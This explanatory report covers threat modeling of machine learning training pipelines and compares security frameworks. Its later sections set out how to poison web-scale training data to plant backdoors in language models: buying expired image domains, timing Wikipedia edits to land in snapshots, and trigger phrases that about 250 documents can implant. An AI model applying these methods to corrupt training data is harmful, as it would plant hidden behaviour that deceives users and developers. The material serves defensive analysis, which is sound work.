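# Threat modeling of machine learning training pipelines and data sourcing

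## The stages of a training pipeline and the questions a threat model asks

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. Its developer chooses a structure, usually a neural network, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples. A large language model has billions of weights and is trained on trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The training pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns raw data into a finished model file.

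Almost no developer makes all the inputs to this sequence. Text comes from strangers' websites, labels from contractors, software from open-source projects, and often the starting model comes from another company. Any of these suppliers can change the finished model, by accident or on purpose. Threat modeling, a practice taken from computer security, means working out such possibilities in advance. The resulting threat model is a written account of what needs protection, who might attack it, what access they would have, and which entry points they could use. An entry point is a place where someone outside the trainer's control can change something the pipeline uses.

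### From raw data to a released model

Most developers disclose little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 family of language models together with the final weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training.

A training pipeline begins with data collection. The raw material for Olmo 3 included web pages, academic PDFs and code repositories, most of it presumably written by people who had no dealings with the institute.

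Labeling means pairing each example with the answer the model should learn, such as a photograph with the word "cat". A language model's first and longest round of training needs no labelers, because the next token in a text serves as the answer. Later rounds use labels in the form of sample answers, judgments about which of two answers is better, and automatic checks on whether a solution is right.

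Curation turns the raw data into a training set. The Olmo team converted PDFs to plain text, removed duplicates across the whole collection, and then decided how much of each source to use, repeating some of the material that scored well for quality. This last step, called mixing, reduced about 9 trillion cleaned tokens to about 6 trillion.

Pretraining uses that mix and the training code, and runs for weeks on a cluster of processors. The larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then in a shorter phase on data heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, and then on data with many long documents. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but follows instructions unreliably, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the software saves during training.

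Post-training makes the base model useful. The version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step first learned to imitate sample answers, some written by other models. It then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on problems where a grader, often automatic, rewarded good solutions.

Evaluation runs alongside all of these stages. The developer scores each version of the model on test questions and uses the scores to choose which version goes forward. For the imitation step alone, the team tried four learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to the weights) and chose among them based on the results. Anyone who can tamper with the test questions can therefore influence which model the developer releases. Release is the last step, when the developer publishes the weights or offers the model as a paid service.

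Even this unusually self-sufficient project used outside components. Its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, derives from one of OpenAI's, and its training code relies on PyTorch, an open-source library.

### Who supplies what

In *SoK*, a study of attackers who help one another, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) divide the pipeline among eight roles and ask what someone in each role could do if they turned hostile.

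| Role | What it contributes | What it could do as an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Raw text, images or records | Plant harmful examples |
| Data provider | The processed training and test sets | Plant harmful examples while processing |
| Code provider | Libraries and repositories for training and evaluation | Insert malicious code |
| Model provider | A network design or a pretrained model | Hand over a model with hidden behaviour |
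| Model trainer | The training run itself | Tamper with the training settings |
| Model owner | Evaluation, and the decision to deploy | Alter the finished model |
| Service provider | Hosting, so that others can send queries | Deploy an altered model, or extract facts about the training data |
| Client | Queries | Infer private training data, or copy what the model can do |

One organisation can hold several roles. The Allen Institute was the data provider, trainer and owner of Olmo 3, whereas a hospital that buys a dataset and uses it to tune a downloaded model is only the trainer and owner, and depends on outsiders for the other roles. Some parties do not fit clearly into the scheme. A person whose web page a crawler collects fits best under "data owner", though that person never agreed to supply anything, and there is no role for the company that rents out the hardware.

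A trust boundary exists wherever data, code or a model passes from one party's control to another's. The receiving party has to decide there what to check and what to accept unchecked. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with other American agencies and with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, sets two conditions for using third-party data. The data must be sound on arrival, and nobody must be able to compromise it afterwards. The second condition is easy to forget, but a dataset that passes every check on arrival may then sit for months in storage that dozens of employees can write to.

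### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

Security analysts usually describe what needs protection in terms of three properties, which all apply to data, code and weights. Integrity means that nobody has altered them without permission, confidentiality means that nobody has seen them who shouldn't, and availability means that they work when people need them. A contractor who slips false answers into a tuning set breaks integrity, a thief who copies unreleased weights breaks confidentiality, and a saboteur who deletes checkpoints breaks availability.

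These categories fit models less neatly than files. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology guide, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies poisoning data to ruin a model's general accuracy as an attack on availability. The model still answers, but its users can no longer rely on it. In 2017, the survey *Wild Patterns* tabulated attacks by goal and by the data the attacker controls, and listed none that breached confidentiality through training data. Duddu and colleagues have since collected 28 papers in which poisoning during training makes a later attack on the finished model easier, and many of those later attacks expose private information. Roughly, the planted examples make the network memorise certain records more strongly, so a client who sends the right queries can tell which records it trained on. Different people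 may plant the examples and send the queries.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) divides attackers into insiders, whom the organisation trusts, and outsiders. Much of the field's knowledge comes from researchers playing the attacker, as the paper's catalogue shows. Of its 93 threats, 55 came from academic papers and 38 from two databases of incidents. Duddu and colleagues also distinguish attackers by conduct. An "honest-but-curious" party follows the agreed procedure but studies everything it can see, while a malicious one departs from the procedure. A cloud host that only looks at customer data calls for different defences from one that edits it.

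Attackers vary in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data and the network's design and settings, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing beyond what an ordinary user sees, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) found that some poisoning attacks work as expected only if the attacker knows the examples on which the victim will test the model, an assumption that earlier papers had left unstated. Security researchers treat knowledge of the defences separately and customarily assume that the attacker has it.

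Access is what the attacker can change. For attacks on training, Vassilev and colleagues list the training data, the labels, the model's weights and the source code. An attacker may control only some of these, and one who can change pictures but not their labels has a harder task than one who can change both.

Duddu and colleagues compress such answers into a tuple of seven entries:

TM = (Obj, Role, Cap, Opt, K_M, I, K_D)

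The entries stand for, in order, the attacker's objective, the attacker's role, whether the attacker is honest-but-curious or malicious, whether the attack adapts to the model's responses, the attacker's knowledge of the model, the number of queries the attacker can send, and the attacker's knowledge of the data. The notation makes it easy to compare two papers that both use the term "poisoning". It doesn't specify where the attacker enters the pipeline, which the role only partly indicates, so an analyst of a real pipeline has to add that.

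Two recent papers assume very different attackers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) assumes an ordinary web user who can post text online. This attacker does not know which pages the crawler will take and has no access to the training code, infrastructure, data or weights, but can test their text on publicly released filtering tools before posting it. They want either to make a future model repeat certain claims or recommendations, or to make the model worse. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows everything, including the weights at every step of training, and can replace a fixed number of examples at will. Few if any real attackers know this much, but the assumption is the right one for testing a defence, because a guarantee that holds against this attacker also holds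 against weaker ones who alter no more examples than it allows for. The first paper's attacker is a better guide to how likely an attack is.

### Data poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data to change how the trained model behaves. (Changing the weights directly is usually called model poisoning.) Formally, let D be the clean training set and T(D) all the altered versions that the attacker's access allows, such as every set that differs from D in at most *n* examples. The attacker picks the version D′ from T(D) whose trained model scores highest on the attacker's objective, which determines the type of attack.

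An untargeted attack is meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker replaces correct labels with wrong ones. A targeted attack forces particular outputs on a few chosen inputs and leaves the model's other outputs unchanged, so that, for example, a malware scanner classifies one specific file as safe. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, which is a feature the attacker chose.

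In one experiment, Duddu and colleagues use a white square of 5 by 5 pixels as the trigger. The training images are colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, so the square covers less than 2.5 percent of an image. Suppose an attacker stamps the square on some of these photographs and labels the stamped ones "truck". The network learns to associate the square with that label because this helps it predict the training labels. It still recognises ordinary cats, but it classifies a photograph of a cat with the square as a truck. In a language model, the trigger could be a phrase, a date or a rare string of characters.

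This is why testing a backdoored model takes two measurements. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports both accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. A developer who measures only clean accuracy may see nothing wrong. Some backdoors may be easier to notice, though. In the white-square experiment, the model's accuracy fell from about 87 to 78 percent at the lowest poisoning rate. That rate is 0.05 percent in the paper's text but 5 percent in its results table, and the table's figure is far more plausible. If accuracy falls that much on clean images, a careful developer would notice.

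An attacker who plants a backdoor by influencing training must also influence what the model later receives, because someone has to present the trigger. A threat model should identify who would do so, which may be the attacker or an innocent user whose ordinary request happens to contain the chosen phrase.

### How training differs from ordinary software

Much of what software engineers know about protecting code from tampering applies to the scripts and servers of a training pipeline, but it applies less well to the data. According to the NSA, models learn their decision logic from data, so whoever manipulates the data manipulates the logic. Training data therefore serves partly as source code, but nobody can review it the way they review source code. At 250 words a minute, and assuming four tokens make three words, one person reading nonstop would need over 30,000 years to read Olmo 3's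 pretraining mix once. Programs can scan it, but only for problems that someone has thought to look for.

Even in a codebase too large for any one person to read, a reviewer can read the ten lines that changed and form a fair idea of what they do. A reviewer can't predict the effect of ten added training documents in the same way, because it depends on everything else in the mix and ends up spread over billions of weights. Developers usually can't rely on proof either. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of formal security proof that cryptographers often rely on, so the main evidence for most defences is that they have worked in experiments so far.

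The damage also tends to appear late. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first large Olmo 3 reasoning model, and the data was collected and curated before that. A page planted before the crawl could easily take half a year to affect a user, and a backdoor can go unnoticed for longer because normal use never includes the trigger. By then the page's author may have deleted it, and other developers may have built on the model. The NSA warns that bad data can compromise those models too.

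A poisoned model is harder to repair than ordinary software, where a programmer can delete a malicious line and ship an update. Deleting a poisoned document from the training set does not change a model that has already learned from it, so the dependable remedy is to train again without it. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of their 56 days of training on 1,024 processors at $2.75 million, excluding the research that produced the recipe. How much of that a developer would have to spend again depends on which stage was poisoned. Bad examples in the post-training data mean going back to the base model and repeating about nine days of work. Bad documents in the pretraining data could mean repeating the other 47 days as well. Saved checkpoints can shorten the job if the developer knows when the model was first trained on the bad documents, but if those documents are scattered through the data,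 the last clean checkpoint may be from near the very start.

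## How published frameworks divide the analysis

An analyst can start a threat model from one of several published frameworks that list threats to AI systems and controls against them. The frameworks overlap a great deal in content and differ mainly in what the analyst lists first and then examines item by item: the phases of a system's life, third-party components, attackers' goals and techniques, or threats to the development environment. This choice affects who can use the threat model and which attacks are easy to overlook.

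### Phases of a system's life

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It contains 13 principles in five phases: four for design, five for development, one for deployment, two for maintenance and one for the end of a system's life. Almost every principle names the parties primarily responsible, such as developers, system operators (who deploy and maintain the system) and data custodians (who control data access and integrity). The analyst works out which of these roles the organisation holds and records how it meets each provision that applies, which produces a list of duties and who is responsible for each.

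In ETSI's usage "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Developers and operators shall analyse threats to their systems, but covering data poisoning in the threat model is only a "should". (A separate provision does require them to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, and ETSI counts poisoning as one.)

ETSI requires developers who use public training data to document where the data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it, because they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. An operator may use a poorly documented third-party model, but must justify the choice in writing, for instance because no other supplier existed, and share that justification with users. The operator also needs a risk assessment and mitigating controls. Anyone planning to use a released model must rerun its evaluations.

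The NSA's data security sheet follows the six lifecycle stages in the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), from planning to monitoring. For each stage, it lists security priorities and whichever of three risks apply: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, which is a change over time in the inputs a deployed system receives. It also gives a checklist of ten practices. The sheet is narrower than ETSI's standard but more specific about data. For example, it recommends that, where feasible, developers keep training data in a signed database that accepts additions but no edits, and check the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database.

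For third-party models, the NSA wants the original developer to certify that the training data contained no *known* compromised data. Limiting the certification to known compromises makes it feasible, but a supplier who never checked for poisoned data could sign it honestly.

The NSA's sheet suggests that slow changes in a system's performance probably mean drift and abrupt ones probably mean an attacker. This advice also has a gap, because a good backdoor causes neither kind of change until someone presents the trigger.

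### Components that someone supplies

Two other frameworks start from components, because a buyer often knows what it is buying but little about how the supplier works. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) released jointly with agencies from seven other countries, covers five components: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. It gives ten key questions across these components, such as how a supplier ensures that nobody has maliciously tampered with the training data. The analyst puts the questions to suppliers and turns the answers into purchasing requirements and contract terms.

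I expect almost any supplier to have a confident answer ready, so the questions are most useful when the buyer can check the replies. NCSC-NZ suggests writing audit rights into contracts. It also recommends holding outside data on isolated systems until automated tests have scanned it, choosing models whose makers list their training sources and known limitations, and keeping a register of model versions the organisation has tested and approved.

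*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, organizes threats in a grid of four components (data, model, application and infrastructure) by two stages (generating a model and integrating it into a product). Each cell has a table of threats, mitigations and impacts. Data poisoning appears at both stages, because someone can corrupt the text a model trains on or the outside sources that a finished product consults. A single entry for data poisoning would hide the fact that these are different problems with different owners.

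The Coalition for Secure AI says that whoever trains the model should keep a manifest of every data source, with its version, origin, checksum, token count and processing steps. The trainer should also keep a tamper-evident record of the mixture weights, which set how much of the training comes from each source, because someone who can edit them can amplify a poisoned source without changing any documents. The coalition recommends a policy against deploying models that lack proper provenance records, whereas ETSI would let an operator deploy them with a written justification. The coalition's policy would also cover models built in-house, since an insider with access to storage could alter their weights and leave few traces.

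### Attackers' goals and techniques

NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to achieve. Analysts typically use it after finding a threat, to give the threat a standard name and look up research on it. The taxonomy also discusses mitigations, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for vetting training data or third-party models.

NCSC-NZ attaches the taxonomy's codes to its own risks, but the two divide the field differently. NCSC-NZ lists five codes under data poisoning, some for attacks on availability and some for attacks on integrity. Low-quality or biased data has no code because it isn't an intentional attack. An organisation that used only the taxonomy could therefore miss an accidental labeling error that does as much damage as a deliberate one.

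ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, extends MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of methods for attacking ordinary computer systems to cover attacks on machine learning. The analyst selects the techniques an attacker would need and arranges them into a path from first access to final effect. ATLAS also lists mitigations, which ETSI cites under several of its principles.

ATLAS includes supply chains, but the Coalition for Secure AI complains that it and similar frameworks mostly address threats to deployed models and don't adequately cover where models come from. NCSC-NZ maps its guidance as a whole to one ATLAS technique, "AI Supply Chain Compromise". That label doesn't distinguish a poisoned dataset from a tampered library, so a threat model also needs a more precise label.

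A threat model should also specify the edition of each catalogue it uses. NCSC-NZ links to the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, while ETSI's standard, published in December 2025, still cites the 2023 edition. ATLAS names also vary between documents, so the identifier AML.T0010 is a safer way to refer to the supply-chain technique than its name.

### Threats during development

OWASP's *Development-time threats* is part of the AI Exchange, a continually updated guide from a non-profit software security project. It distinguishes three ways to poison a model, according to where the attacker acts. The attacker can manipulate the training data, manipulate the weights, code or settings inside the development environment, or tamper with a finished model before the victim obtains it. The analyst decides which apply and follows links to named controls. Many controls come with a note on how far international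 standards already cover them, so a company with a conventional security programme can see what it still needs to add.

OWASP treats development separately because machine learning engineers work with real data there, while ordinary software teams usually test with fake data and keep the real data in the live system. Machine learning engineers also run a lot of third-party code in the development environment. OWASP therefore recommends restricting access to the training environment more tightly than access to the environment where engineers prepare the data. Testing the data as it enters the training environment can then catch poisoning that happened at a supplier or during preparation.

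OWASP defines suppliers more broadly than the other frameworks by including other departments of the same organisation, so a dataset from another department needs a provenance record too. For models from less trusted sources, it suggests inspecting the file and the network's structure before loading the model, then running it in isolation while monitoring for unexpected network or system activity. These tests are good at finding malicious code but much less likely to reveal a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoored model can give wrong answers without making any suspicious system calls.

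### One attack in four frameworks

Some image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each trainer has to download the images themselves. If a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. Trainers who download the dataset after that get the buyer's picture with the original caption. The frameworks put this attack in different categories.

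| Framework | Where the attack belongs | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Data supply chain, under curated web-scale datasets, as "split-view poisoning" | The curator publishes a hash of each item and periodically downloads the items again; the trainer discards anything that fails the hash check |
| ETSI | Development phase, principle 8, on documentation | The developer records the address of each page and when the download took place |
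| Coalition for Secure AI | Data component, model generation stage, under data poisoning | The trainer keeps provenance records and a manifest with checksums |
| OWASP | Development security, under integrity checking | Hashes verify the dataset's entries |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code. A trainer who compares hashes at download will therefore notice if a picture has changed since the curator saw it. ETSI's record doesn't block changed files, but it helps developers investigate afterwards. If a developer learns that a domain changed owners in March, and their log shows they downloaded from it in January, they can probably rule that domain out. ETSI's standard recommends recording the address and time but doesn't require it, so a developer can meet the mandatory part with a record too vague for this check.

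NCSC-NZ points out that hash checks don't cover changes made before publication. If an attacker bought a domain before the curator compiled the list, the attacker's picture would pass every check, because the curator would have hashed that picture. Hash checks would also reject pictures that a website had resized for harmless reasons, so a trainer who strictly enforces the checks loses some good data.

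The hash has to come from the curator, who usually works for a different organization than the trainer. The NSA addresses curators directly. ETSI requires developers to release hashes for the model components they share, but has no equivalent requirement for the entries in a public dataset. If the curator published no hashes, the trainer can compute them after the first download, but this only protects later downloads.

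In the NIST taxonomy, the label for buying a domain that supplies training data depends on what the buyer does next. The buyer could lower a model's accuracy, change its output on one chosen input, or plant a backdoor. An analyst who starts from the domain can cover all three with one entry and one control, while one who starts from the attacker's goal would write several entries and have to notice that they share a control.

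### Attacks that span stages

Dividing the analysis by phase gives each control an owner, and controls without an owner tend not to be implemented. But an attack can pass through several phases without any owner seeing enough of it to worry. If someone plants a backdoor through web text, for example, the data custodian sees an odd page that looks harmless, the tester sees normal scores, and months later the operator sees one strange answer.

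ETSI partly allows for this. Developers must tell operators about threats they can't resolve, operators must tell users, and the asset inventory must show how assets depend on one another. Most of these requirements pass information from developer to user. Whether an operator's report of a strange answer reaches the person who chose the data depends largely on the developer's general policy for vulnerability reports.

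The problem is harder when there are several attackers. Duddu and colleagues study collusion, in which one attacker deliberately uses an attack to make another attacker's more effective. To predict it, they compare the factors that the first attack changes with those the second depends on. For example, poisoning can add unusual records to the training data, which increases memorisation. An attacker trying to tell whether a given record was in the training set relies on memorisation, so the method predicts collusion. It predicts no collusion if the first attack worsens the conditions for the second, and makes no prediction if the two share no factor.

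The method fits the 28 papers that Duddu and colleagues surveyed, in which poisoning worsened six kinds of later problem, including the recovery of training records and unequal treatment of demographic groups. The argument that poisoning helps a later attacker depends on those papers, and Duddu and colleagues report the direction of each effect but not its size. Only one of their own five experiments involved poisoning, which appeared to hinder the later attack, as they had predicted.

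In that experiment, the second attacker tried to copy an image classifier by training a new network on the classifier's answers to 25,000 queries. The copy was 85.91 percent accurate when the classifier was clean and 78.93 percent accurate when it carried the white-square backdoor at the lowest poisoning rate. The backdoor had lowered the classifier's own accuracy by a similar amount, and the copy was about as accurate as the original both times, so the drop overstates how much the backdoor hindered copying. The rate at which the copy and the original agreed is a better measure, and it fell from 89.58 to 84.39 percent. With only 2,500 queries, however, average agreement didn't fall.

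The other four experiments, which did not involve poisoning, showed that one attack could strengthen another. In one of them, the first attacker could see gradients, the signals that tell training how to adjust the weights, and used them to reconstruct photographs of faces from the training set. The second attacker tried to determine whether the training set was split evenly by sex or 90 to 10. This attacker's accuracy rose from 63.44 percent to 87.66 percent when reconstructed photographs replaced three quarters of its own practice data.

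Duddu and colleagues classify both of these attacks as happening after training. But they give federated learning as an example of how the first attacker might see gradients. In federated learning, several parties train a model together without pooling their data, and the gradients are visible during training. A phase-by-phase analysis could put one attacker under development and the other under deployment, and judge each a minor concern.

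Collusion matters most for attackers who look weak on their own. Someone who can already read a model's weights doesn't need a partner to copy them. To account for collusion, an analyst can reasonably review the finished threat model again, comparing entries in pairs to see whether one attacker gains something that another lacks. Twenty entries make 190 pairs, so the analyst would need to start with pairs where one attack clearly helps the other, such as an attack that reveals training records and one that works better with them.

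### Whether frameworks prevent compromises

ETSI, the NSA and NCSC-NZ recommend their practices without reporting how often attackers succeed against organisations that use them compared with similar ones that don't. Such a comparison would be the most direct evidence for a framework, but it would be difficult to make. Backdoors can stay hidden, so nobody could count successful attacks reliably, and organisations that adopt a framework may already be more careful. ETSI has a companion document for assessing conformance, but conformance only shows that an organisation did what the standard requires.

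The agencies also acknowledge that individual controls have limits. The NSA calls filtering malicious material out of web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" and considers it impractical, for now, to prescribe precise methods. NCSC-NZ warns that it can be hard to verify how well security tools for machine learning work.

It is also unclear how much poisoning occurs. NCSC-NZ writes that joint reporting on AI data security "confirmed" that adversaries are already poisoning training data, apparently referring to the NSA's sheet. But the sheet's sections on poisoning describe no actual attack. They call poisoning through web data a viable threat, based on 2023 research into how cheaply someone could do it. NCSC-NZ also mentions 2025 research that found several organisations had been victims of data poisoning, but it doesn't name the study or give any details of the cases.

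## Poisoning through data collected from the web

Developers of large models copy much of the public web, and anyone can put text or pictures there. An outsider who wants to change what a model learns therefore doesn't have to break into anything if they control a page when someone copies it.

For years, researchers studying poisoning usually assumed that the attacker could already alter the training set, and measured how much damage would follow. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how someone with little money and no inside knowledge could get poisoned data into the training set. It identifies two ways, each of which depends on a delay in how people assemble datasets.

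### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

The expired-domain attack from the last section is an example of split-view poisoning, so called because the curator and later trainers see different versions of the same page. Years can pass between the two views, and the attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the page.

Carlini and colleagues looked up which images in ten datasets were hosted on domains that had lapsed and were for sale. At 2023 prices, about $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, each a list of several hundred million captioned images. Older datasets had more lapsed domains, but new ones had some too. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1 percent of it, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to compile the list.

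The buyer can't change the captions, so the researchers tested whether an attack could work with the existing ones. They picked images in LAION-400M whose captions suited an attack, replaced 1,000 of them (0.00025 percent of the dataset) in their own copy, and trained an image model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in the intended way 60 percent of the time. Attacks designed to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent worked over 90 percent of the time.

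People were still downloading these datasets. The researchers bought six lapsed domains for each dataset, logged the requests, and counted over 800 downloads in six months that a hostile owner could have poisoned. Their own server returned only error messages. They also looked for signs of attacks by searching two datasets for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found one match, which belonged to a domain speculator serving advertisements. But in LAION-400M they examined only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with changed images, so they could have missed a small attack.

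Some of this has since been fixed. By the time the paper was published in 2024, six datasets, including LAION-400M, had released hashes of their images' contents. The researchers had also added hash checking to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the download requests they saw. The check is optional, though, and COYO-700M has only a looser hash that tolerates small changes to an image and that an attacker can fool. Three datasets released after the paper first circulated had no hashes.

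Trainers also have a reason to leave the check off, because it can discard a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A trainer who enforced the hashes would lose over 60 percent of the images still online, most of them presumably harmless.

### Edits timed to land in a snapshot

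The other attack, frontrunning, suits sites where bad content doesn't last. Wikipedia's editors often revert vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time is unlikely to be there when someone collects the page. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on the live site, so developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia that it publishes twice a month. But an attacker who edits an article just before the snapshot reaches it gets the edit into the published copy, where it stays even if an editor removes it from the live page soon afterward.

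The timing is easy to predict. The English snapshot starts on the 1st and 20th of each month, and several programs work through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. An article that the last snapshot reached five hours after starting will probably come up about five hours into the next one. In symbols:

t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t₀′)

Here t₀ is when the snapshot starts and t is when it will reach the article, while t₀′ and t′ are the same two times for the previous snapshot. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could usually predict t to within about an hour. About 32 percent of the bad edits that editors eventually reverted had lasted longer than that.

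From these figures they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles. They used only the public edit history and made no edits. They expect that limits on rapid editing and bans on offending IP addresses would keep a real attacker well below 6.5 percent. Smaller Wikipedias are often more exposed because their snapshots take less time and are more predictable. Across the other languages they studied, the median estimate was 8.2 percent and the highest was 25.3 percent.

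*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* proposed that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or delay each snapshot and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshot procedure.

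Neither remedy works for a crawl of the whole web, because there is no trusted earlier copy to compare pages against, nobody moderates the web as a whole, and a page can change completely for legitimate reasons. The attacker in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* posts comments on other people's pages, which doesn't require buying a domain or timing an edit. Text planted by any of these routes must still survive curation, which removes most of what crawlers collect.

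### How much poison is enough

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. This makes large models look safer, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per weight, so a model ten times larger gets ten times as much data, and an attacker has to poison ten times as much text to reach the same percentage.

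Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning up to that time. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, at 20 tokens per weight, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of data. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

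Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor produces gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score that is higher for more improbable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to backdoor a model of any size. With 250, the backdoor worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The effect was about equally strong in the largest and smallest models, even though the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text. It also appeared at similar points in training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

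To check that this result wasn't specific to gibberish, Souly and colleagues tested a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They started from a half-trained public model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion weights, and continued its training with the poisoned data. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in a few training steps. Fine-tuning experiments showed the same general pattern.

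The difference between the two kinds of budget is easiest to see in numbers. Let D be the number of tokens in the training set, L the average length of a poisoned document, and r the share of tokens the attacker must control. A percentage-based threat model requires

n = r × D / L

documents, which grows with D. A count-based threat model fixes n instead, so the share, r = n × L / D, shrinks as D grows. The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with a budget of 0.1 percent, a figure common in earlier work.

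| Training run | Tokens | Documents needed at 0.1 percent | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035 percent |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016 percent |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 5.5 trillion | about 3.3 million | 0.000008 percent |

The last row is an extrapolation, since nobody has tested 250 documents in a run of that size. If the count does hold, it changes which attackers a developer should worry about. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in Olmo 3's data, so even someone who controlled all of it could not poison 0.1 percent of the documents. But 250 documents would be a tiny fraction of Wikipedia's share. A threat model would therefore include the Wikipedia attack if it set the attacker's budget as a count rather than a percentage.

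The count also affects how a developer should judge a filter. A filter that catches 99 percent of poisoned documents will probably stop an attacker who plants 250, but if the attacker plants 25,000, about 250 will still get through. Whether planting that many is realistic depends on the route. Comments are easy to post in bulk, while 25,000 Wikipedia edits just before a snapshot would attract attention.

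Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of behaviours and note that more complex ones might need more data. They didn't establish whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, so they don't claim to have shown an end-to-end attack. In the Pythia experiments, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in.

The experiments also used less training text relative to model size than is now common. The two smaller models were trained on at most 40 tokens per weight and the two larger ones on 20, while Olmo 3's largest model was trained on about 170. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether 250 documents still suffice when a model is trained on several times more clean text than the rule of thumb suggests.

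### Whether the effect survives later training

Most people use models that have been through post-training, so a backdoor matters much less if post-training removes it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to study whether poison added during pretraining persists in a finished chatbot. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then used only clean data to teach the models to imitate good answers and to prefer better answers over worse ones.

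The researchers tested four behaviours in separate models. Three needed a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating the private text in a prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, stating a falsehood or favouring one product over another, needed no trigger, so it could affect any user who asked about the subject. After post-training, one poisoned model still generated the claim that California is larger than Texas.

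All of these survived post-training except compliance with harmful requests. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100 percent of prompts containing the trigger, and on other prompts the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones. It persisted even at a poisoning rate of 0.001 percent, or a million tokens, which is about 2.4 times as many as in the 250 documents of the later experiment. The amount of poisoned data needed for the gibberish backdoor to survive post-training may therefore not be much more than the amount needed to plant it. However, Zhang and colleagues counted any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model as persistence, which is a low bar.

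In a test by Souly and colleagues, however, further training almost eliminated the language-switching backdoor in the poisoned Pythia model. As a stand-in for safety training, they used 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, which taught nearly the opposite of the planted behaviour. Safety training similarly teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and compliance with such requests was the one planted behaviour that did not persist in the chatbots. Ordinary post-training data, by contrast, contains nothing about what to write after a meaningless trigger. Post-training is probably best at removing behaviour that it directly contradicts.

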